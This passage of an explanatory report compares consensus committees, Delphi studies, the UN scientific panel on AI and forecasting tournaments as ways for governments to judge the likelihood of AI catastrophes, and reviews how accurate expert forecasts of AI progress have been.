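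This is more informative than "cannot be ruled out", because readers learn that experts are divided, but they do not learn how many experts hold each view or what "modest" means in numbers. Two readers could interpret "modest" very differently, as Morgan found when he asked scientists about the word "likely". The writers could have obtained numbers by polling their own advisers anonymously, although a panel nominated by governments would not represent the whole field.

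### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025. An open call that autumn attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. The selection took account of expertise, region, gender and government nominations, with no more than two members of any nationality.

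The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel includes people from companies, whom the Academies might exclude from a study of AI regulation. The selection criteria focus on AI and related fields, which suits a general report but may leave the panel short of specialists on subjects such as biological weapons.

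The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The report describes wider consultation with outside experts as a later step and mentions no independent review before publication.

Such a review might have caught several mistakes. In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where the panel presumably meant "unanimous". The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while a later chapter gives roughly 60%, for the United States, compared with 1940. The panel also puts the increase in Firefox fixes at 1,000%, although its own figures imply at least 1,300%. None of these mistakes changes a main finding, but they make it harder to trust figures that readers cannot easily check.

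The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, and it does this well for published research. For instance, it contrasts American data showing falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect. But it does not reveal disagreements among its own members. The report represents their "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell whether one person or 15 rejected a particular sentence.

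The panel lists areas in which it could not reach confident conclusions, including biological misuse, effects on jobs and whether regulations work. It cites numerical forecasts for the economy, including the median from a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. It gives no comparable figures for catastrophic risks and instead describes them in words, saying for example that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

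The co-chairs used stronger language in the United Nations (2026) press release. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is logically close to saying that catastrophe cannot be ruled out. Ressa said that the risks, including those "to our species", were too high. These are the co-chairs' own statements, so journalists should not attribute them to all 40 members.

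The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report share people and sources. Bengio leads or co-leads both, the German computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf contributed to both, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the earlier report, including for its "evidence dilemma". The panel could easily have repeated any misjudgment of evidence in that report. Their agreement should count for less than agreement between two groups that had examined the evidence separately.

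### How quickly findings about AI date

A report can be out of date by the time it is published. Work on the first International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them before the report came out in January.

Test scores are the findings that go out of date fastest. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on CyberGym, in which AI agents try to reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. A committee that tested models at the start of a study lasting the average 18 months could therefore publish a score that was several times too low. The panel's own figures also soon needed updating. It gave a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported 74.2% in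 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model with that score could use tools such as web search, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

Statements about what AI cannot do are also fragile, because a single success refutes them. A success at any laboratory in the world was enough to disprove the claim that "no available tool can design a virus." Findings that AI can do something usually last longer, although their practical importance may change. For example, AI tools can still design toxins, but better screening could make the designs harder to turn into physical products.

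Findings tend to last longest when they do not depend on what a particular model can do. For example, someone still has to make a biological design before it can hurt anybody, and a company still has to install a security fix before it helps. Even these findings can change as automation spreads. A committee can make its findings more durable by dating each claim about capability, naming the models or tools it examined, and stating what result would overturn the claim, so that officials who read the report a year later know what to check.

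The groups have also begun to publish more often. Bengio's team released two short updates in October and November 2025, between its annual editions. The UN panel plans briefs on single topics and a full report in 2027. Bliss told ASU News that AI needs continuous rapid assessments alongside longer studies. Frequent updates keep facts current but leave less time for review, and experts who work quickly can make small errors, as the UN panel did.

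### What a government could do with each report

| | Academies' biosecurity study | Academies' cybersecurity consultation | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to release | About 16 months from the president's order | No start date given; probably over two months | About a year after the previous edition | Ten months from the resolution, four from the first meeting |
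| Who answers for the text | 12 members and the Academies | Three authors | The chair and writers | 40 members, in "broad consensus" |
| Own probabilities of catastrophe | None | None | None | None |
| How dissent shows | Members may publish a dissent | No separate procedure described | The text describes disputes among experts and may note dissent | The text describes disputes in research, but not among members |
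| Recommendations | Yes, to named agencies | No formal ones | None | None, by mandate |

The biosecurity study is the easiest to act on because it recommends actions for particular agencies. An agency could fund better screening or start monitoring new data sets without first interpreting the report. The cybersecurity consultation is more useful for urgent decisions, such as whether to spend money on software repairs sooner. Since it has only three authors, a careful official would ask a few other specialists whether they agree.

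The two international reports are better suited to negotiations, in which each government might distrust evidence from another's experts. The UN panel may matter most to countries without AI testing institutes of their own. According to the United Nations report, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. For them, a free assessment by a panel with members from every region could be more useful than a deeper study written for one government. Its assessment will not cover military uses of AI, which the General Assembly excluded from the panel's work.

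None of the four reports would be enough to settle a decision that depends on a probability. The pandemic programme in the earlier example breaks even at a probability of 10%. An official could learn from these reports which obstacles have to be overcome for an AI-generated design to cause an outbreak, and which of them are weakening, but not whether the probability is above or below 10%.

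## What tests show about accuracy and changes of mind

The official in the pandemic example could run a Delphi study or ask committee members for private estimates of the probability, but the answers would help her only if such estimates tend to be accurate. Since the 1960s, researchers have compared methods by giving small groups questions with known answers. More recently, they have collected forecasts about AI and waited to see which came true.

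### RAND's and Campbell's experiments

Most participants in RAND's 1968 experiments were paid students from the University of California, Los Angeles. Dalkey wanted questions they could not answer from memory but could reason about, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Two of the experiments compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion.

In one test, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group discussed ten questions and answered another ten by questionnaire. The groups used opposite methods on each question, so RAND could compare the methods on all 20. For discussions, a group had to choose a leader at random, list everything relevant it knew, and work out several ways to reach an answer before trying to agree. For questionnaires, the members gave four rounds of estimates and saw the median and quartiles between rounds. A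 block of five questions took about two and a half hours with either method.

The questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on seven. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 26% of the time. Dalkey reported that the result was not statistically significant, although a supplementary test based on ranks favoured the questionnaires.

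In the other experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave a third set of estimates. The table shows how the accuracy of the group medians changed.

| Stage | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the later discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
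| From first to last estimate | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Feedback improved four more answers than it worsened, while discussion improved only one more than it worsened. According to Dalkey's summary, discussion made estimates less accurate more often than not, but this experiment alone does not support that. Everyone saw the feedback before the discussion, so the experiment did not test how discussion would have changed the original estimates.

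The most lopsided result came from a study by Campbell, which Dalkey describes. Graduate students, some with business experience, made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. One group went through four Delphi rounds, and the other could use any method they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the other group's on two. If the indices were independent, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. But economic indices often rise and fall together, so a group that correctly judged the direction of the economy could forecast many of them more accurately.

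Campbell then asked the groups to meet and agree on forecasts for four or five of the indices. Discussion worsened seven of the nine forecasts by groups that had used Delphi, but improved six of the nine by the other groups. Perhaps discussion improves forecasts when people have not yet exchanged views systematically and worsens them when they have. The pattern may also be partly statistical, because forecasts already close to the truth have less room to improve.

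### What the later studies add up to

By 2001, Rowe and Wright had found 16 studies that compared Delphi with a simple average of estimates, taken either from people who never interacted or from the Delphi panel's own first round. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

The 12 favourable studies vary widely in strength. Five reported statistically significant gains, though two of these may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better on most but not all questions, or by a margin that could be due to chance. The remaining two found gains only under certain conditions. In Jolson and Rossow's experiment, panels improved only on questions from their own fields. In the other study, further rounds improved estimates of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen. That result is discouraging for AI risks, where forecasters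 are asked whether something will happen, such as a catastrophe by 2030.

Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups and one in which it did worse. Their counts of ties differ. The abstract of *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reports two, as does the main text of the 2001 chapter, which adds a study with mixed results. The chapter's abstract reports one. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) left out two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left three studies in favour of Delphi and one against.

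A tally of this kind covers few studies and gives a narrow win in a small experiment the same weight as a large one. If the methods were equally good, a split of five to one or wider would occur about 22% of the time, and one of three to one or wider about 63% of the time. The 12 to two result against averaging is much harder to attribute to chance, since a split at least that wide would occur only about 1% of the time. Even so, Rowe and Wright warn that the improvement is not always large and may not justify the time and expense.

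Brockhoff (1975), the study with mixed results, gave groups both almanac questions and forecasts. Delphi was more accurate than discussion on the almanac questions but less accurate on the forecasts. Rowe and Wright point out that the forecasts may have been harder. Still, a sponsor who wants forecasts should be wary of a tally based mostly on almanac questions.

### Discussion between private estimates

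Researchers have also tested a compromise called the nominal group technique. Members write down their estimates alone, discuss them face to face, and then write new estimates alone. The organisers take the average or median of the final estimates, so the members don't have to agree on a joint answer.

Rowe and Wright cite six studies that compared the nominal group technique with Delphi. Two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. Miner (1979), one of the three that found no notable difference, also tested groups whose leaders had been trained to direct a discussion well. These groups did better than Delphi groups on a measure that combined the quality of a decision with members' acceptance of it. The weakness of ordinary meetings may therefore come less from discussion itself than from the lack of private estimates or a capable chair.

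Graefe and Armstrong ran a larger comparison with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They formed 44 groups, most with four to six members, and assigned 11 groups to each of four methods: discussion, Delphi, the nominal group technique and prediction markets, in which people buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on the correct answer. Each group had one hour for ten questions. In one, students had to estimate the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

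| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary discussion | 7.21 |

The Delphi groups' average error was 22% lower than that of the discussion groups, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could have missed a real advantage of this size. Delphi was significantly more accurate than discussion on two questions and was not significantly less accurate on any. It was also significantly more accurate than a simple average of the students' first estimates, while the nominal groups and markets were not.

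The students' opinions of the methods were a poor guide to accuracy. They found face-to-face discussion more cooperative and effective than Delphi, although the discussions had the largest average error. Delphi participants perceived the most disagreement in their groups but had the most confidence in the results. Graefe and Armstrong conclude that participants' satisfaction with a process is not evidence that it produced a good answer. The same applies to committee members' satisfaction with their report.

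### Sackman's attack and the replies

In his 1975 book, Sackman criticized conventional Delphi for vague questions and hurried answers. He also called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged companies and governments to stop using it until researchers had established its principles by experiment. He judged it by the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for psychological tests, and concluded that the questionnaires were untested, the choice of experts was unsystematic, and the agreement was the product of "manipulated group suggestion".

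His recommendation went further than his evidence supported. He examined about 150 studies and admitted that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. A questionnaire that falls short of professional standards can still produce better estimates than a meeting.

Sackman's book prompted a whole journal issue of responses, according to *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978). Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's creators, called the book a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconceptions, but he accepted that many criticisms of the method were justified and that it needed more research. Another commentator, Twiss, thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but had gained some credibility because RAND published them. OBrien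 reviewed the research and concluded that nobody had yet established the method's validity, 25 years after its invention.

Most of the experiments in Rowe and Wright's tallies came after Sackman's book. They answer part of his complaint by showing that Delphi usually does at least as well as an ordinary discussion, but they do not show that Delphi's long-range forecasts are reliable.

Sackman's claim that experts and laypeople give much the same answers is harder to assess. O'Brien describes a two-round Delphi study on the future of communications in the home, in which 26 experts and 25 housewives gave very similar answers. Other researchers found little difference between the views of science leaders and engineering students on how technology would change American values. But these studies didn't check the answers against what later happened, so both groups could have been equally wrong.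 In another study, expert forecasts of US national output from 1953 to 1963 missed by $10 billion on average, compared with $12 billion for a forecast that repeated the previous year's increase.

Checks on real Delphi forecasts are rarer than laboratory experiments. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The predictions had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. One failure is weak evidence about the method in general, but a follow-up like this is more relevant to a sponsor than another test with almanac questions.

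### Why these results transfer poorly to AI risks

Students who estimate the number of telephones in Africa have little reason to defend their first guess. Experts know more, so they could gain more from exchanging reasons, but they may also have taken a public position on the question, which could make them less willing to change their minds. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

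The questions differ even more. An almanac question already has a recorded answer, and Campbell's economic forecasts covered only a short period in a field with plenty of past data. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research on expert estimates of major accidents. They argue that expert judgment plausibly deserves special weight only where the causes are local and well understood. An AI catastrophe has little relevant history and poorly understood causes, the conditions under which they think all forms of expertise are weakest.

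The experiments also compared Delphi with a weak version of a committee. RAND's discussion groups had about half an hour per question, and Graefe and Armstrong's had six minutes. A consensus study takes 18 months on average, and its members can read the literature, question witnesses and answer outside reviewers. Months of studying evidence might correct errors that a student group would miss. But the student groups had no famous professors or formal ranks, and Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to perform worse when such hierarchies exist.

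Laboratory versions of Delphi are often weak too, because they may leave out the experts' reasons or stop after two rounds. Rowe and Wright compare these experiments to racing dogs against cats with a Pekinese, rather than a greyhound, representing the dogs.

Neither they nor Graefe and Armstrong cite any test of a Delphi panel against a National Academies committee, so a sponsor should not conclude from the five to one score that Delphi would be more accurate than a consensus study. A fair test would put the same questions to both, require numerical answers and check them against the eventual outcomes, but committees rarely publish the numbers such a test would need.

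### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test of forecasts about AI risks so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They made forecasts alone and then debated them online, at first with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for giving persuasive reasons. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

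By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results of three language-model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
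|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives the actual results a probability about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models contributed to all four results, so they are not independent evidence. On any single result, the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'.

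The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not on other subjects. Across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters did in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI are therefore weaker evidence of superior judgment than the table suggests.

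Participants were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. A panel's median is therefore usually better than a randomly chosen member's estimate, as Dalkey expected, but a sponsor should compare it with a simple extrapolation whenever past data exist.

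### Arguments that changed few minds

The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from one another and settle on similar estimates, but Scott Alexander's essay *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not. After months of debate, with rewards on offer, the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about eight. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' figure was 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

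Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) studied this disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* through an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what divides them. The 22 participants formed two groups, one concerned about AI and made up entirely of experts in the field, the other sceptical and made up mostly of superforecasters. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

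The participants also searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement seems to be about how soon disaster could come and what form it would take, which a single question about 2100 would not have revealed.

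Some experts might be sceptical because they don't know the arguments well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, so the survey does not show that learning about it makes people worried. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics heard the arguments directly from concerned experts and barely changed their views, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation.

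These exercises were not Delphi studies, but they tested one of the method's main assumptions, that experts will revise their estimates when they see good reasons. RAND's 1951 panel narrowed its bomb estimates from a hundredfold range to about a twofold one, but organisers of a panel on AI catastrophe should expect stable disagreement. If their panel starts out similarly split and quickly converges, they should look for new evidence in the rationales before concluding that the experts have persuaded one another.

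### How forecasts of AI progress have scored by late 2026

Later forecasts have mostly repeated the tournament's error. In October 2026, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a Forecasting Research Institute survey series that Todd joined in August 2025.

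| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

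Todd was more optimistic than most other forecasters on both tests. He attributes his errors partly to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which led him to forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected steady progress to add a fixed number of points to a score, when at low scores it tends to multiply the score. A forecaster who sees a rise from 2% to 4% should therefore expect a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

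The largest error was about research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

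His review is not neutral, because he had argued in 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, chose which forecasts to discuss, and scored himself. But the numbers are specific enough for others to check, and he reports errors in both directions. For example, he now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

Predictions by prominent individuals give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and found that only one had come true, that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. The sample is very small, and it is unrepresentative because an anonymous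 website chose the predictions for their prominence. The results are also compatible with Todd's findings, since he agrees that company leaders were too optimistic about dates.

The forecasts were better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right, even though they had underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. Inferring the economic effects from test scores alone would have led to an overestimate.

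### Accuracy about capabilities and about catastrophes

Similarly, the recent record mainly tests forecasts of whether AI will acquire a dangerous capability. Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on whether people or AI systems will use that capability to cause harm and whether defences will hold, which the record largely does not test.

Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 20% chance of acquiring some dangerous ability by 2030, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate is 0.2%. A worried expert puts the same probabilities at 80% and 25%, which gives 20%. If AI does acquire the ability by 2030, the sceptic raises her estimate fivefold, to 1%, and the expert raises his to 25%. Her forecast of the ability was much less accurate than his, yet the gap between their overall estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to 24. They now disagree only about what people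 and AI systems will do with the ability, and neither has a track record of predicting that.

The tournament's data also give no reason to prefer one side's view of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In RAND's experiments, people who did well on half of the questions tended to do well on the other half, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. Skill carries over between similar questions, but nobody has shown that people who are better at forecasting test scores or hydrogen prices are also better at forecasting human extinction.

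A forecasting platform can be well calibrated on average and still be unreliable on the questions that matter most to a government. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

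*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. This makes it much cheaper to get a second opinion on a panel's short-term forecasts. Researchers still have to find out how far the systems' accuracy falls on less ordinary questions, including conditional ones about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a new safeguard would change the risk of catastrophe.

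More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The results will show whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate hold different views on extinction from those whose forecasts were not, but they won't show whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate for 2100. Even humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't settle that, because both forecasts gave it a probability of at least 97%.

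## Choosing a method and combining methods

Sponsors can't use accuracy records to decide which method suits questions like the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the choice depends on the question, the deadline and the purpose of the answer. Other fields offer little help. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues found no prescriptive guidance for health care and compared five protocols instead.

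### Six things to settle, in order

The sponsor should first check what evidence exists. If trials, test results or incident records bear directly on the question, a committee is the best way to examine them critically and question the people who produced them. If there is little evidence beyond experts' beliefs, a Delphi study or a set of interviews can at least record those beliefs accurately. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, advise organisers to work out what data would answer the question and look for them before recruiting anyone.

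The choice also depends on whether officials need a number or an explanation. They need a number if their decision has a break-even point, like the pandemic programme that pays for itself at a probability of 10%. Delphi studies and formal interviews supply numbers, while committees seldom do unless their statement of task requires it. Officials who want to know how a harm could occur, or why experts disagree, will learn more from exploratory interviews or a committee's report.

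More expertise will not end a dispute about values. A quick way to identify one is to ask people on each side what finding would change their minds. If nobody can name one, they are probably arguing about values, or about facts that nobody can observe in time to inform the decision. A policy Delphi can set out the best arguments on each side, but the decision on a value dispute belongs to elected officials.

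A Delphi study can take a few months, whereas a National Academies consensus study takes 18 months on average after the contract is signed. The Academies will consider changing a report in progress if the technology is moving quickly, but not once the report is published. If the answer will be out of date within a year, the sponsor should choose a fast method and budget for repeating it.

A committee is the better choice if the answer must carry public authority, because its members sign the report, outsiders review it and an institution defends it. A committee is also better for questions that depend on confidential information, which it can hear in closed sessions or in private interviews with company staff. A Delphi study is a poor choice for such questions because the organisers send each expert's reasons to the whole panel.

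When these answers conflict, the nature of the evidence and of the dispute should take priority, because they determine whether a method can answer the question at all. For example, a minister may want an authoritative probability of an AI catastrophe and need it within six weeks. No method can provide that, but a panel can give her its members' estimates, labelled as such.

### What the Academies' evidence rule leaves to other methods

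Hanea and colleagues would use expert judgment only where other data are insufficient and more are hard to get. The National Academies have almost the opposite rule, against taking on work with an insufficient evidence base. Following both rules seems to mean using Delphi studies and interviews for unprecedented AI risks, rather than fact-finding committees.

A committee asked to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 would have no studies from which to derive the figure, and the Academies' name would make a guess look like a finding. A Delphi panel lacks the same evidence, so its figures show only what its members believe.

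A sponsor can often satisfy the rule by changing the question. A committee can break a feared catastrophe into steps, report which steps researchers have studied, and name the observations that would show that a step is becoming easier. The National Academies' 2018 report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* gave officials a framework for identifying risk factors, which the Academies say readers can use alongside the 2025 study of AI and biosecurity. The 2025 committee's "if-then" strategy takes the same approach. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the report, calls the strategy a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

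Officials may misread such a map and take "no evidence that AI helps with this step" to mean that the step is safe. For each gap, the committee should say whether researchers looked and found nothing or never looked. The map may also leave out a route to disaster that no committee member has thought of, so interviews with outsiders are still worthwhile.

The Academies' principles do not define "insufficient", so their leaders have considerable discretion. The Academies also want a decision-maker who can act on the advice, and they reject projects that appear to have a foregone conclusion. They would therefore reject a request to document why advanced AI is dangerous, however much evidence there was.

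### The main biases compared

*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 common biases in individual and group judgment. The table combines the most relevant of these with some that come from the procedures themselves. No experiment has ranked the methods on every bias, so the second column is a judgment based on how each method works.

| Bias | Method most exposed | Visible sign | Remedy |
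|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Delphi study with open recruitment | Volunteers' estimates differ from those of invited experts | Publish results by recruitment route |
| Anchoring on the group's figure | Delphi study | Answers move towards the median without new reasons | Send reasons first, statistics later |
| Loss of dissenters | Delphi study | People who left had more extreme estimates | Recalculate with their last answers |
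| Free riding on others' effort | Large Delphi panel | Very fast answers, few comments | Ask fewer questions and require reasons |
| Dominance by high-status members | Committee | Members' estimates converge on the chair's | Poll members before they talk |
| Neglect of facts only one member knows | Committee | The report cites only widely read studies | Ask each member what others may not know |
| Vague compromise | Committee | The main conclusion is true at both 1% and 30% | Require numbers and report splits |
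| Availability (recent or vivid events seem more likely) | Interview | The expert's reasons centre on one recent incident | Review older evidence first |
| Cueing by the questioner | Interview | Answers repeat the interviewer's examples | Ask open questions first |

A remedy for one bias can make another worse. For instance, anonymity protects junior experts from dominant colleagues but makes it easier to answer carelessly. Wintle and colleagues report that people use more of the available information when they must explain how they reached a judgment. Judging them by outcomes works less well, because they may concentrate on pleasing an audience. Organisers can therefore keep experts anonymous but ask them to justify every estimate in writing.

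### Ranking many risks in three months

A regulator with three months to rank 24 AI risks should commission a Delphi study, because a consensus study would take too long and a few interviews would not show how widely experts agree. The regulator would need a faster process than Saeri and colleagues used. Their three rounds alone took three months, and their paper appeared about seven months after the last round.

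Two rounds with a shorter questionnaire would fit into 13 weeks. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues suggest dividing the questions among several groups when time is limited. Four groups of 12 experts could each rate five or six different risks, plus two risks that every group rates. If one group rates the shared risks much higher than the other groups do, its remaining ratings are probably also too high to compare fairly with theirs. Recruitment and a pilot would take three weeks, each round two weeks, and the break between rounds one week, which would leave five weeks for late answers, analysis and writing.

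The regulator also has to decide what the ranking is for. In Saeri and colleagues' study, overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th by severity. Neither list shows where a regulator could achieve the most, because the researchers did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk. Suppose the panel gives risk A a 10% probability and risk B 4%, and both would do equal harm. If the best available measure against each would cut A's probability by a tenth and B's by half, A would fall by one percentage point and B by two, so B should come first.

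The questionnaire should name a measure for each risk and ask how much it would help. The regulator should publish three or four broad tiers, since small differences between averages do not justify exact ranks. Self-selection remains the main bias, and 48 experts are too few to represent the whole field.

### Judging whether current systems help attackers

An agency asking whether today's AI systems materially help attackers should use a small committee, because there are trials, developers' tests and records of real attacks to examine. The statement of task should define "materially", for example as doubling the share of novices who complete a difficult laboratory procedure.

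Suppose that 8 of 100 novices grow a virus with help from an AI model, compared with 4 of 100 who have only a search engine. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 11 percentage points, so the trial is compatible with both no effect and a large one, despite the apparent doubling in success. Committee members can notice this, ask whether the novices had enough time and look for a second trial, whereas a Delphi panel that averaged opinions about the result would add little.

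A rapid expert consultation is the better format because a consensus study might describe models that developers have already replaced by the time it is published. The agency commissioning it should check beforehand whether the experts can see confidential test results, and repeat the consultation when much more capable models appear. If the agency needs a formal consensus finding to justify a regulation, it can commission a longer study of a slower-changing question, such as which obstacles any attacker has to overcome. In both formats, the experts would still depend on developers for unpublished results. Independent testers could reduce that dependence by rerunning a sample of the tests.

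### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A panel of experts cannot settle disagreements about how to weigh a safeguard's benefits against its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion a year and cuts the annual probability of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Two people can accept these estimates and still disagree about whether to pay for it, because one gives more weight to possible victims and the other to what else the money could buy.

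A government should therefore have experts estimate the risks and the effects of precautions, through a committee or a Delphi study depending on the evidence. It should then use a policy Delphi to develop the strongest case for each possible limit, have members of the public discuss those arguments, and leave the decision to elected officials. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, estimates that participatory exercises cost from £10,000 to £500,000 or more. Wintle and colleagues cite a Canadian hydroelectric project in which planners combined technical expertise with the knowledge of local residents and Indigenous communities. This gave the planners a broader understanding of how changes in flow would affect the river, and more of the people concerned found the result acceptable.

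Separating the two tasks also protects the estimates from bias. An expert who knows that any risk above 1% will lead to a ban has a reason to answer 1.1% if she wants the ban and 0.9% if she doesn't. Officials can avoid this by collecting estimates before they announce a limit, although they may then be tempted to choose a limit that current systems already meet. Whoever writes the briefing material for a public discussion can also bias its outcome.

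### Interviews, then a Delphi study, then a committee

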